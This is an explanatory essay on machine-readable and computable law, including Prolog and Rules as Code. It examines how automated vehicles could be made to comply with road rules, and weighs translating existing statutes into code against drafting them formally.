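# Machine-readable law and automated vehicles: writing road rules that software can check

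## What machine-readable law is

Machine-readable law is law that a government publishes in a form software can process. It ranges from statutes with labelled headings to rules that a program can run. The stronger kind is computable law, which lets software work out from the facts of a case whether somebody followed the rule. Genesereth (2021), in *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, sums up the difference from a legal search engine as "Answers, not documents!" The idea first proved useful in tax. It now interests people who build and regulate automated vehicles, which can drive themselves without human control in at least some conditions. These vehicles must follow the rules of the road, the laws and official codes on how people must drive, and legislators wrote nearly all of those for human readers.

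### One speed limit, worked through

Take a road with a posted limit of 50 km/h. To judge whether a car kept to it, a program needs the rule itself and some facts: where the car was, when, and how fast it was going. It also needs definitions that tie the words of the rule to those facts. Where does the stretch of road begin and end? Is "speed" the speedometer reading or the speed a satellite receiver calculates? From these the program computes a verdict, which is simply its answer: kept or broken. Written out in plain words, the rule might look like this:

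```
vehicle v breaks the limit at time t
  if v is on road section s at time t
  and L is the limit on s, at time t, for vehicles of v's kind
  and the speed of v at time t is greater than L
```

Formalisation means restating a legal rule in a language with exact syntax and meaning. An experiment that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti presented in 2013 suggests that even a speed limit is harder to formalise than it looks. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. They all used the same speed data and limits. Some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

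Some of that spread may come from inexperience, since the programmers had no training in law. But a lawyer would have run into the same gaps. Legislators wrote speed limits expecting an officer to stop a car once, so they had no reason to settle whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or several hundred. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers also faced a choice between the letter of the law (a ticket for every excess) and its intent (small excesses go unpunished). The choice mattered because the test car crept over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would accept it if she could build in an exception for herself.

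The four lines above check only whether a car is complying at a single instant. A car choosing its own speed may need little more than that, but those programmers had to count offences. Counting takes further rules, which must come from somebody with the authority to make them.

### Three levels of machine-readability

At the lowest level, a publisher tags the text of the law to mark its structure. The main international standard for this is Akoma Ntoso, which grew out of a United Nations project on information systems for African parliaments. The standards body OASIS adopted it in 2018. It uses XML, a notation that labels pieces of text, so that software can distinguish a heading from a subsection and a cross-reference from ordinary words. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes further layers above these. One holds metadata, where an editor can record that a subsection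 changes the meaning of a section elsewhere. Another is an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things a document refers to and the relations between them.

With tags like these, software can find the section that sets our speed limit, the date it took effect and the later order that amended it, but it cannot tell whether a driver broke the limit. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, identifies the missing capability as normative inference, the step from a set of facts to the obligations and permissions that a rule attaches to them. Tagging is also laborious, because a legal expert who knows the markup well has to analyse each document by hand. Ma and Wilson blamed this for what they saw in 2021 as strikingly low adoption. Some large publishers have still managed it. The UK's National Archives, for example,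 converted its whole collection of legislation in 2014.

At the next level up, a road authority can publish the legal values themselves as data, for example in a table where each row gives a stretch of road, its speed limit, the hours when the limit applies and the class of vehicle it covers. Software can then look up the limit for a lorry at a particular place at eight in the morning, which it could not find in the parent statute even if the text were fully tagged. The table does not include the rules that govern how the limits apply, such as whether an ambulance on call may exceed them. Those rules are set out elsewhere.

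Executable rules are the highest level, and the only one that counts as computable law. Given the facts of a case, the program returns a verdict, often with the chain of reasons behind it. It cannot check whether those facts are true or whether its programmers interpreted the law correctly. The levels work best together. For example, an executable speeding rule can take its value of *L* from published data, and tags let a person trace the rule back to the section that authorises it.

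### What a formal language fixes

A formal language has exact rules for which expressions are well formed (its syntax) and for what each of them means. In the notation of school arithmetic, for example, "speed > limit" is well formed and "speed limit >" is not. The first expression is true whenever the first number is larger than the second. These rules don't determine whether the number stored under "speed" matches how fast the car was going. That depends on how the data is linked to events in the world, through a sensor, a map or a person typing it in.

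These are worth distinguishing because mistakes in them have different effects. A syntax mistake is easy to catch, since the computer refuses to run the program. A mistake of meaning is worse because the program is still valid in the formal language, so no machine flags the error. Wiles asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate four English legal statements into a formal language. Three of the results ran and looked right but encoded the wrong rule. Two placed an obligation on the wrong people, and the other measured a distance with the wrong geometry. The test is too small and the model too old to show much about how often this happens now. Even a program with correct syntax and meaning can wrongly find that a driver broke the law if a sensor misreads a sign.

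### From symbolic logic to Rules as Code

People tried to write law this exactly before software could run it. Layman Allen (1957) argued in *Symbolic Logic*, published in the *Yale Law Journal*, that a good deal of litigation comes from unintended ambiguity that a little logic would remove. He broke a provision into numbered elements and showed the logical connections between them with a small set of marks, a method lawyers could use with a pencil.

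Allen's best example is the word "if". When a statute attaches a legal consequence to some fact, courts sometimes hold that other facts could lead to the same consequence, and sometimes that the legislature, by naming one fact, excluded the rest. One of Allen's stock examples is the sentence "Mr Smith commits a traffic violation if he parks overtime." The strict reading ("if and only if") would make overtime parking the only violation, while the loose reading allows for others. The strict reading is plainly wrong here, but the right choice is much less obvious in an unfamiliar statute. Allen proposed putting one horizontal line between condition and consequence for "if" and two for "if and only if", and keeping ordinary wording for cases where the legislature wants to leave the matter open.

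Allen's marks are of limited use against ambiguity. Ma and Wilson describe his analysis of a section of the Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind a sale. He found eight possible readings, but courts tended to settle on one because other sections of the act supplied the context. Ma and Wilson also object that the marks deal only with uncertainty in sentence structure. Uncertainty in the words themselves, as with "reasonable", is often deliberate, and rearranging the lines can't remove it.

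In the 1980s, researchers moved from writing law in notation to running it as a program. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, credited Allen and translated much of the 1981 act into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They chose the act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law when they began in 1983. Under its opening provision, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act takes effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled there. In the program, this provision becomes a rule with one conclusion and a list of conditions.

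The program works backwards from the conclusion. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule that ends in citizenship and then tries to establish each of that rule's conditions, using further rules if necessary. When no further rule applies, it asks the user for facts, such as when Peter was born and who his father is. The user can ask why a question matters or how the program reached its answer. The act does not define some of its terms, such as being of good character. For these, Sergot and colleagues let the program assume that the condition was met and include it in the answer, for example that Peter is a citizen provided he is of good character.

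Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules, and ran some 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They tested the program on only a limited number of cases and never intended it for official use. As they added later sections, they repeatedly had to revise rules that had looked finished. For example, "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date", because one section allows a child to become legitimate when its parents marry. Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that such revision is unavoidable. One can prove that a conclusion follows from the rules, but not that the rules match the statute; people have to read both and compare them.

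Tax software reached millions of people. Genesereth's standard example is TurboTax, an American program that takes a user's figures, computes the tax due and fills in the forms. Wiles argues convincingly that tax was automated first because the inputs are mostly numbers, dates and reference codes, the facts are already digital and documented, and the legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic. People still cheat, but mainly by putting real events into the wrong accounting category before the calculation starts. Programmers still make legal judgements when they write tax software. According to Robohub, the law professor Harry Surden has remarked that TurboTax contains many such decisions, and that the US tax authority accepts them more or less without question.

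If private programmers are interpreting the law anyway, a government might prefer to publish the code itself. This idea underlies Rules as Code, a movement that gained much of its present following from a 2020 OECD report. The report argued that an official machine-readable version would save every agency and company from making its own translation, and would keep the results closer to what lawmakers intended. The same year, the Australian state of New South Wales issued its regulation on community gaming, which covers activities such as charity raffles, in code alongside the ordinary text. An organiser answers online questions about the type of game, the gross proceeds, the total value of the prizes and whether the prize is money, then learns whether the game is lawful and whether it needs an authority (official permission).

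Ma and Wilson tried the questionnaire and noticed that every answer had to be yes, no or a number. They found the same pattern in related tools. The gaming code runs on OpenFisca, an open-source platform for rules that reduce to arithmetic. Catala, a programming language that lawyers and computer scientists designed together, is for tax and benefits law. So the movement has mostly succeeded with law that resembles tax law.

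### Why driving is harder than tax

Applying even a speed limit differs from applying a tax rule, because a taxpayer's income is already a number in a file, whereas a car has to perceive the limit. Since 2024 the European Union has required new cars to carry intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current limit and can warn about or restrain speed. EVKX's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* explains that most systems combine a camera that reads signs with limits stored in a map. The software has to work out which of the two is current and whether the sign applies to the car's lane, its vehicle class and the time of day. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, from an owner's manual, lists possible causes of error, including a sign on a nearby road, glare from the sun and mistakes in the navigation data.

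In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, measured how often three cars displayed the wrong speed limit. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the best and the worst. The BMW i5 displayed the right limit over 98.39% of the distance driven, and the MG ZS over 91.3%, just above the threshold for EU approval. When Thatcham scored the same cars on each change of limit, the figures fell to 90.3% and 74.3%. Scores based on distance are higher because long stretches with an unchanging limit add many correct miles, while an error at the start of a short low-speed zone barely lowers the total. Three cars are a small sample, but all three at times displayed limits that do not exist in UK law. Software that used one of those limits to check for speeding could apply the rule correctly and still return a worthless verdict.

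On the road, the facts also change by the second, whereas a tax return describes a year that is over, and the taxpayer can correct it later. Thatcham disregarded delays of up to two seconds before a car showed a new speed limit, but a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 27 metres in that time. The problem extends beyond displays. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reported in September that Tesla's system, which steers and accelerates under a driver's supervision, frequently exceeded limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where the law forbids overtaking them.

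Many road rules also require judgement because they use words like "safe" or "reasonable". Lawyers call these words open-textured, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to new cases. Even a numerical limit can need exceptions. Genesereth gives the example of a husband speeding slightly while driving his pregnant wife to hospital, and notes that lawmakers could never list all such cases, so courts deal with them afterwards. The nationality program returned vague terms to the user as conditions. That is sensible when the user is an official reviewing a file, but it doesn't help a car approaching a cyclist to be told that overtaking is lawful if the gap is reasonable.

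## Why automated vehicles might need rules they can check

A human driver who comes up behind that cyclist decides on the spot whether the gap is reasonable. In an automated vehicle the software decides, and its developers had to prepare it for the cyclist long before the trip. The argument for giving such vehicles rules that a machine can check starts from there:

1. An automated vehicle must obey traffic law.
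2. No human driver is on board to interpret that law.
3. Developers and regulators must show that the vehicle complies, across far more driving than lawyers could ever review.
4. Therefore software has to compute whether the vehicle complied.

The three premises are roughly true, but each has exceptions that change what the software would have to compute. The conclusion applies only to tests of driving and does not settle how legislatures should write statutes.

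### The duty to obey traffic law

UN Regulation 157 is the international standard for systems that drive a car within its lane while the person behind the wheel looks away. Under clause 5.1.2, the activated system "shall comply with traffic rules relating to the DDT in the country of operation". The DDT, or dynamic driving task, is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking and watching the road. The clause doesn't list the rules, so a manufacturer that sells one model in France and Poland has to work out both countries' rules for itself.

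Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving goes further. It requires the vehicle to be able to follow, on its own, the traffic rules addressed to drivers. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking road law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk state, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. A remote supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre. The vehicle can meet this requirement to stop only if it can detect that its next move would be illegal, so the German law supports the argument for checkable rules better than any of the others.

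In the United States, the duty to comply with traffic law comes from the states. Nevada, which in 2011 became the first state to legislate for automated vehicles, requires them to be capable of complying with its traffic laws. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, produced a model act in 2019 that makes a company, the "automated driving provider", the legal driver, so the company answers for a breach.

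California writes the duty to obey traffic law into its permits for commercial service. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that it designed its system to respond to the road "in compliance with all provisions of the California Vehicle Code" and with local ordinances, except when a move is necessary to enhance the safety of the occupants or other road users. The manufacturer must also promise to have any necessary software update ready by the day a change in those rules takes effect.

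Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". The act defines "legally" as travelling with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so it does not require perfect compliance. In June 2025, the government set out plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. Pilots of driverless passenger services could begin in spring 2026.

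These differences affect what the software has to check. To apply California's wording, a program would have to judge whether an illegal move was necessary for safety, which is an open-textured question. The British wording requires a rate of infractions. Estimating that rate means counting infractions over a great many miles, and somebody must first decide what counts as one offence, as the 52 programmers' mock tickets showed.

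### People at the other end of a radio link

Companies employ people who can help an automated vehicle from a distance, even when it has no driver on board. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces a California statute, signed on September 30, that defines these jobs. A remote assistant gives a stuck vehicle advice or a new goal, while a remote driver steers and brakes it in real time. The legislature declared in its findings that automated vehicles depend on people who supervise and intervene when necessary.

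Such people can answer slow questions, for instance how to get round a fallen tree. They are little use for fast ones. California already gives companies 30 seconds to connect an emergency official with a remote operator, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 400 metres in that time. Help also runs short when many cars need it at once. Senator Cortese’s office, in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 robotaxis belonging to Waymo, the largest American operator. Emergency crews trying to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. (Dave Cortese wrote the bill, so the office had a reason to pick bad cases.)

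So a human can still interpret the law whenever the vehicle can wait. Behind the cyclist it usually can't, and waiting creates legal problems if the car is blocking a junction or a fire engine.

### More driving than lawyers can watch

Companies with California permits logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, one lawyer working full-time would need about 250 years to watch the recordings at normal speed. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles over a longer period that began in 2023. Developers also test in simulation, which the California DMV accepts as supporting evidence when a company applies to change where or how its cars operate.

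Lawyers could watch a random sample of the footage rather than all of it, which would work well for common violations but not for rare ones. If a car commits some violation once every 10,000 miles, a thousand hours of footage at the same average speed would cover 20,000 miles, and the lawyers would expect to find two cases. That is far too few to show whether the latest software update made the violation more or less frequent, and they would have to watch another thousand hours after the next update.

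Regulators can also select which driving to review based on notable events. The California DMV collects reports of collisions, hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. This takes few resources and catches much of what matters most, but it misses violations that don't trigger a report, such as a car drifting across a solid line on an empty road at night. Software that computes compliance would find those if someone had defined crossing a solid line in terms of position and time.

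### How regulators handle violations in 2026

For now, enforcement relies mainly on police officers seeing violations. Since July 1, 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car commit a violation can issue its manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* requires the notice to include at least the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the licence plate. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the department, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

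The notice carries no fine, but ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* quotes the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman, who doubts that this matters much. Koopman argues that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that tracking violations may be enough to change its behaviour. The record will be incomplete, though, because it depends on where officers happen to be. The DMV can follow up a notice by demanding distances, relative speeds and the braking and steering commands that the car's software issued. A monitor, a program that checks recorded driving against a formal rule, would need much the same data.

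Starting July 1, 2028, SB 1246 adds financial penalties for companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews. A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of the duties to send a technician promptly and to warn local authorities of a fleetwide failure. The maximum is $10,000 if a commercial vehicle obstructs emergency work and more than 30 minutes have passed since an official requested a technician. In an August 2025 case cited by Senator Cortese's office, a highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get into and move a car stranded near a grass fire. Software could check the 30-minute limit from two timestamps, but it would be harder for it to decide what counts as obstruction or to weigh the severity and mitigating circumstances that the statute requires the court to consider.

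Officials already have one power that comes close to a machine-readable road rule. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a local emergency official can declare an area off limits, and the company operating the automated vehicles then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The official can identify the area by coordinates or just a street address, so someone at the company may still have to convert the location into a form the software can use.

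The heaviest sanction of the year came on November 11, when the DMV restricted Waymo's permit and barred it from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The department said that Waymo's earlier corrective actions had not stopped its cars from entering work zones. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) counts 13 incidents in closed freeway work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, some involving cars that drove past ramp closure signs, and reports a recall of 4,000 robotaxis. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned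 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California restriction stays until the company corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

In these incidents, the cars more likely failed to recognise the closures than misinterpreted the law, which is fairly clear about driving into a closed road. A formal copy of the Vehicle Code on board would not have fixed that, although published data on closures might have helped. Recognising police is also an old problem. In 2014 Google's self-driving car, the forerunner of Waymo's, registered pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs and could not have distinguished an officer waving traffic to a halt.

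Texas has moved in the same direction as California. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new regulations will require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Neither state requires companies to hold a formal version of the state's traffic law.

### Dutch traffic law and three kinds of car

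In 2017 Henry Prakken, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examined what a fully automated car would have to do to comply with Dutch traffic rules. Most of these rules are concrete, because road users have to coordinate quickly, and they hardly ever refer to a driver's state of mind. There are also fewer of them than in tax or social security law, and they change less often. These features make them better suited to formalisation than most law.

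Some road rules are vague. Drivers must keep right as much as possible, and must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. Other rules use terms that are clear to people but hard for machines to interpret. For example, road users may not cut through a motorised funeral procession, so an automated car has to be able to tell one from an ordinary queue. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous.

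Court decisions on damages add further demands. A motorist who hits a pedestrian or cyclist almost always has to pay, even without having broken a rule, because Dutch courts expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes and rarely accept that an accident was beyond the motorist's control. In one case the court remarked that cyclists riding in the dark without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam. An automated car would also need to allow for such behaviour to keep its owner out of court.

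Prakken compares three ways to build a car that can cope with all this. In regimentation, engineers design the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and verify the design against a model of lawful driving before release. The car never reasons about law. This approach is limited because engineers can't foresee everything a car will meet in traffic.

A reasoning car stores the rules in a formal language and works out what they require as it drives. Existing logics handle the structure of Dutch traffic law well, including exceptions and the priority of a police officer's order over a sign, but they do not help with vague terms. Lawyers use precedents to interpret such terms, but the Dutch cases are too few and too varied to give a moving car useful instructions.

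The last design is training, in which the car learns lawful behaviour from examples and practice. It never consults a rule, and its behaviour isn't guaranteed to be lawful, so engineers have to test how well it drives.

Prakken argues that developers need formal law for all three cars, not only the reasoning car. For example, a car might choose the fastest lane in a motorway traffic jam. One article obliges drivers to keep right, another lifts that obligation in a jam, and an officer's gesture can override both. To approve the lane-changing behaviour, the engineer therefore has to reason from the whole set of rules rather than a single article. Prakken thinks that doing this reliably requires a formal specification.

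This claim may be too strong. A competent lawyer could work through those three rules by hand, and Dutch traffic law is small, which makes it easy to formalise but also easier to master without formalising it. The claim becomes more convincing as the number of situations and software releases grows, since somebody would have to repeat the manual work each time.

Prakken argues that a car's behaviour should be rule-guided rather than rule-governed, with the law as one factor alongside social convention, the purpose of the trip and common sense, and sometimes giving way to them. People build cars to get from A to B, and drivers sometimes break rules in ways that everybody accepts. For example, they keep pace with traffic moving a few miles an hour over the limit, or pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden and nothing is coming.

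That is a fair description of good human driving, but it is harder to accept from a company. The police overlook one driver who speeds in a line of traffic, but a company that programs a whole fleet to do the same has adopted a policy, and it is unclear who has the authority to approve it. California's exception is for safety, not for keeping up with traffic. The German law requires the car to stop safely and turn to a human supervisor. Neither leaves a manufacturer much room to rely on its own sense of what is socially acceptable. Prakken points out that even a rule-guided car needs some account of what the law requires. Without one, nobody could tell when or how often the car had departed from the law.

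### A car that learned to drive well

If a car trained on an enormous amount of good driving hardly ever breaks the law, it isn't obvious why anybody would need formal rules. People learn to drive mostly by practice, and examiners judge their behaviour without inspecting their reasoning. Dutch traffic law is likewise concerned almost entirely with what a driver does. Learning also tends to work where formal rules are hard to write. It is easier to show a system thousands of cars passing a parked delivery van than to define how far right is "as much as possible" when the van is there. In 2016 Google described its approach as giving the car basic capabilities and then "lots of practice in a wide range of situations", and developers have since handed much more of the driving to learned models.

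This is a persuasive argument about what belongs inside the car, but somebody still has to decide which driving was good. Human drivers speed and roll through stop signs, and a system that learns from them will pick up those habits unless its developers filter them out. That filter is a compliance check. Regulators face the same problem when they assess the finished system. "Hardly ever breaks the law" is a claim about a rate, much like the British standard, and it can't be checked until somebody has defined a violation and counted how many occur.

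A driving test is also less reliable for a machine than for a person. An examiner can trust a short drive because human learners mostly fail in familiar ways, but a machine that drives well for millions of miles may still fail where few people would. The work zones are a plausible example. Changes in the law can also be harder to handle with a learned system. If a legislature changes a passing distance, an engineer can edit a written rule, whereas a learned system may need new examples. Somebody then has to check that the system follows the new rule and that nothing else has got worse.

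Developers can also test a car without a formal version of the law, by using a playbook, a set of scenarios that the car has to handle, and letting experts judge the results. Prakken takes up a warning from Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero, who wrote in 2014 that a playbook contains an unwritten model of traffic law. That model may be incomplete or too simple, and outsiders can't easily check it. This is a good reason to make the tests explicit. Software can usually run explicit tests for rules about distances, speeds and times.

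### Formal tests for ordinary statutes

A developer can write a computable test for a vague rule without settling what the rule means. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, stops in about 32 metres. Allowing a little for reaction time, a developer might choose a test that a car fails if it drives through a light that turned yellow while the car was more than 40 metres from the line. No statute contains that number, and a court might excuse a driver who was 45 metres away on a wet road with a lorry close behind. The test only has to be strict enough that a car which passes it is very unlikely to have broken the law, and the statute doesn't have to change. Researchers in Germany have similarly turned parts of their road code into measurable conditions. Prakken suggests that industry and government could agree on such standards together,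 perhaps borrowing from the guidelines that insurers use to settle claims.

A car that keeps too strictly to one rule can break another, because traffic law also forbids excessive caution. In 2015 police in California stopped a Google car that was doing 24 miles an hour in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its speed at 25 for safety. The car would have passed any test for speeding, but the police held that it had broken a rule against driving so slowly as to impede normal traffic. A useful set of tests therefore has to check for both faults, and where keeping a safe margin for one rule would break another, somebody has to choose between them.

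The argument from automated driving is not enough to show that statutes themselves must be formal. If every manufacturer writes its own tests, two companies may judge the same manoeuvre differently. A regulator could fix this problem by publishing one official set of tests under the existing law, leaving courts free to overrule them. Prakken adds that a formal specification would let legislators check whether their own priority rules resolve every conflict. This would be useful for drafting, but legislators could do it and still enact ordinary prose. Human drivers, cyclists and roadside officers who write notices have to read the same rules, so a formal statute would also have to remain readable to them. The case for drafting traffic law formally from the start has to rest on other grounds, such as avoiding the labour and errors of translating it afterwards.

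## Translating existing law or drafting it formally

The nationality program, TurboTax and Wiles's experiment all took the descriptive approach, which restates ordinary English rules in a formal language. The English text remains the law, and the formal version may describe it correctly or incorrectly. In the prescriptive approach, legislators draft or redraft the law itself so that it has a formal meaning, and programmers implement that meaning instead of working it out for themselves. In *When logic lays down the law* (2018), Bjørn Jespersen, Ana Borges and colleagues call their project "prescriptive rather than descriptive" because they offer a model for future laws and no advice on how to read the present ones.

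Wiles calls the two approaches English-first and code-first, and some people in the Rules as Code movement speak of digital-first drafting. "Prescriptive" also has a different meaning in regulation, where a prescriptive rule leaves little discretion. A 50 km/h limit is prescriptive in that sense, unlike a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, but translating an existing limit into code is still the descriptive approach.

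### The two workflows

Suppose a statute requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist. Under the descriptive approach, a programmer, ideally working with a lawyer, identifies what the statute leaves open, such as whether the gap starts at the car's door mirror or its side, and whether it ends at the handlebar or the cyclist's elbow. The programmer looks for guidance and case law, picks an answer to each question and writes the rule. A lawyer then compares the rule with the statute and tests it on sample cases. If a court later reads the statute differently, the court's reading prevails and the programmer has to correct the program.

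Under the prescriptive approach, the same questions come up earlier and different people answer them. The drafters must define both ends of the gap before the legislature votes, because software can't run a rule with an undefined distance. Lawyers and traffic officials check that the draft does what the policy intended, while software checks it for contradictions. The legislature then enacts either the formal text or prose that matches it closely. Developers receive a specification, so they no longer have to guess where to measure the gap.

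Jespersen and colleagues describe the drafting as a loop. The drafters first work out thoroughly what the regulation has to achieve. They then choose an ontology, which for overtaking might contain vehicles, cyclists, positions and times, and restate each provision using only logic and the items in that ontology. If a provision won't fit, they go back, change the ontology and continue. Once every provision is formal, they check the whole against a list of requirements. The nationality team followed much the same loop, but it could change only its program, whereas drafters can also change the law.

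If the legislature raises the distance to 2 metres on fast roads, the descriptive approach requires every agency and company with its own translation to notice the amendment, interpret the new words and update its program. Until it does, the program applies the old law. Diver points out in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that people generally accept that official collections of legislation run a little behind. An outdated program is more dangerous, because it can impose its answer automatically and people may trust the answer simply because a computer produced it. Courts can also change what a statute means without changing its wording, so the translators have to follow case law too.

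Under the prescriptive approach, an amendment directly changes the formal text. The drafters can rerun their tests before the vote, and developers can see which lines changed. Companies still have to install the new version in their vehicles and test it.

In both approaches, the work an amendment causes also depends on how well the rules are organised. When Wiles asked GPT-4 to formalise "Every man is obliged to run", the model produced a working rule that simply declared its subject to be a man. Doing this throughout a large rule set makes amendments laborious. If forty traffic rules each contain their own definition of a cyclist, a legislature that extends the word to riders of electric scooters must make forty edits instead of the one that a shared definition would need.

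### Drafting text and code together

Few legislatures are likely to let logicians draft their bills. A less drastic option is parallel drafting, in which a team writes the prose and the code together and uses each to revise the other. New Zealand's Better Rules project tried this with a single team of policy analysts, legislative drafters, service designers and software developers. Normally each group would finish its part and pass it on. With early versions of the code, such a team can run test cases and show ministers and the people affected what a proposal would do. If a test shows that someone the policy was meant to help would be denied a permit, the drafters can still fix the wording. The legislature enacts ordinary prose, and courts interpret it as they always have.

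Diver, who is wary of much of Rules as Code, sees little danger in this use of it. He seems right, because a mistake in the code has no legal effect and the team can discard the code once the bill has passed. But there is little evidence that writing the code improves legislation. One of the project's experiments covered only one part of one statute, to keep the problem manageable, and some rules, according to its report, don't suit machines. Success on one part is weak evidence that the method would work for a whole road code, where a general rule such as the Dutch ban on endangering traffic can override any of the specific ones.

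Parallel drafting is easier when the lawyers can read the code. RegelSpraak, which the Dutch tax authority uses, is a controlled natural language, a restricted form of ordinary language that people can read and software can execute. (Logical English, a relative of the Prolog in the nationality program, is another.) It builds on RuleSpeak, a set of guidelines for writing business rules clearly. Every RegelSpraak rule states a result, then "if", then the conditions. A condition may compare only certain kinds of thing: yes-or-no values, numbers, dates, items from a fixed list, or the role that a person or object has. The real rules are in Dutch and concern tax, but an English road rule on the same pattern might look like this:

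```
The speed limit for a vehicle is 50 km/h
if the vehicle meets all of these conditions:
  - its road is in a built-up area
  - its road has no posted limit
```

A driver could read this without training. "All of these conditions" makes it clear that every condition must be met, and "in a built-up area" has to be a yes-or-no value that somebody has recorded for the road. But the writer can't add "unless the circumstances justify a higher speed", because it doesn't match any permitted kind of condition.

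The tax authority runs its RegelSpraak rules in internal systems and on its website. They make the annual budget changes easier to handle and give the authority one central version of its fiscal rules. Jespersen and colleagues mention an earlier project called POWER, which the authority started in 1990 to manage the whole path from writing legal texts to implementing them. The authority's use of RegelSpraak is official and large-scale, but it is still the descriptive approach, because the rules restate tax statutes that exist in ordinary Dutch. The authority values the RegelSpraak rules because they are "only interpretable in one way", though the statutes behind them may still have two readings.

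Catala, the language for tax and benefits law, deals with the same gap through literate programming. The programmer copies in each provision and writes its code next to it, so that a reader can compare the two line by line. A lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, with the lawyer explaining each provision and checking the programmer's interpretation. The layout also helps after an amendment, because the code that needs revising is next to the text that changed.

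Catala's designers had French fiscal law in mind, and people have since used the language for part of the US federal tax code. Its compiler, which turns Catala into a program a computer can run, can also produce code in general-purpose languages that an agency can build into its existing software. The designers relied on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that the compiled program keeps the logic of the Catala rules. No proof covers the translation from the French statute into Catala, which depends on the lawyer and programmer who write it together.

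### Requirements for a computable law

Jespersen and colleagues' checklist for drafts is meant only for machine-enforced laws with clear categories and plenty of numbers. It excludes matters such as criminal intent, which people have to infer from circumstances. The list grew out of the EU limits on truck and bus drivers' hours, which software already enforces. A company that makes legal software for road transport funded the project, so it had a commercial interest in such laws, but readers can judge the requirements on their merits.

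First, if the legislature keeps ordinary language, no provision may have two linguistically possible meanings. For example, a rule that a parked car must display a permit or a badge should make clear whether displaying both is allowed. A legislature may accept several readings as equally valid, but then it has to write each one out and join them with an inclusive "or". Like Allen's marks, this requirement doesn't remove the vagueness of words such as "reasonable".

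The law also needs a clearly bounded ontology, which sets out what kinds of things the law covers, how they can interact and, by implication, what it does not cover. A road code that recognises motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians has to place somebody pushing a bicycle, or a delivery robot on the pavement, in one of these groups or leave them out. Drafters who settle this in advance can tell the standard cases from the marginal ones.

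Next, the law must be decidable, which means that some procedure can determine from any correct data about an action within the law's scope whether the action was legal. A "reasonable speed" rule fails this test because no amount of data on a car's position and velocity can settle the question until somebody supplies a threshold. The procedure must also be feasible, which means that it finishes with a reasonable amount of time and memory. Jespersen and colleagues add a condition they call locality. Whether conduct in one week was lawful should not depend on events any number of weeks away, because an inspector may no longer have the records. The EU driving-time rule breaks this condition.

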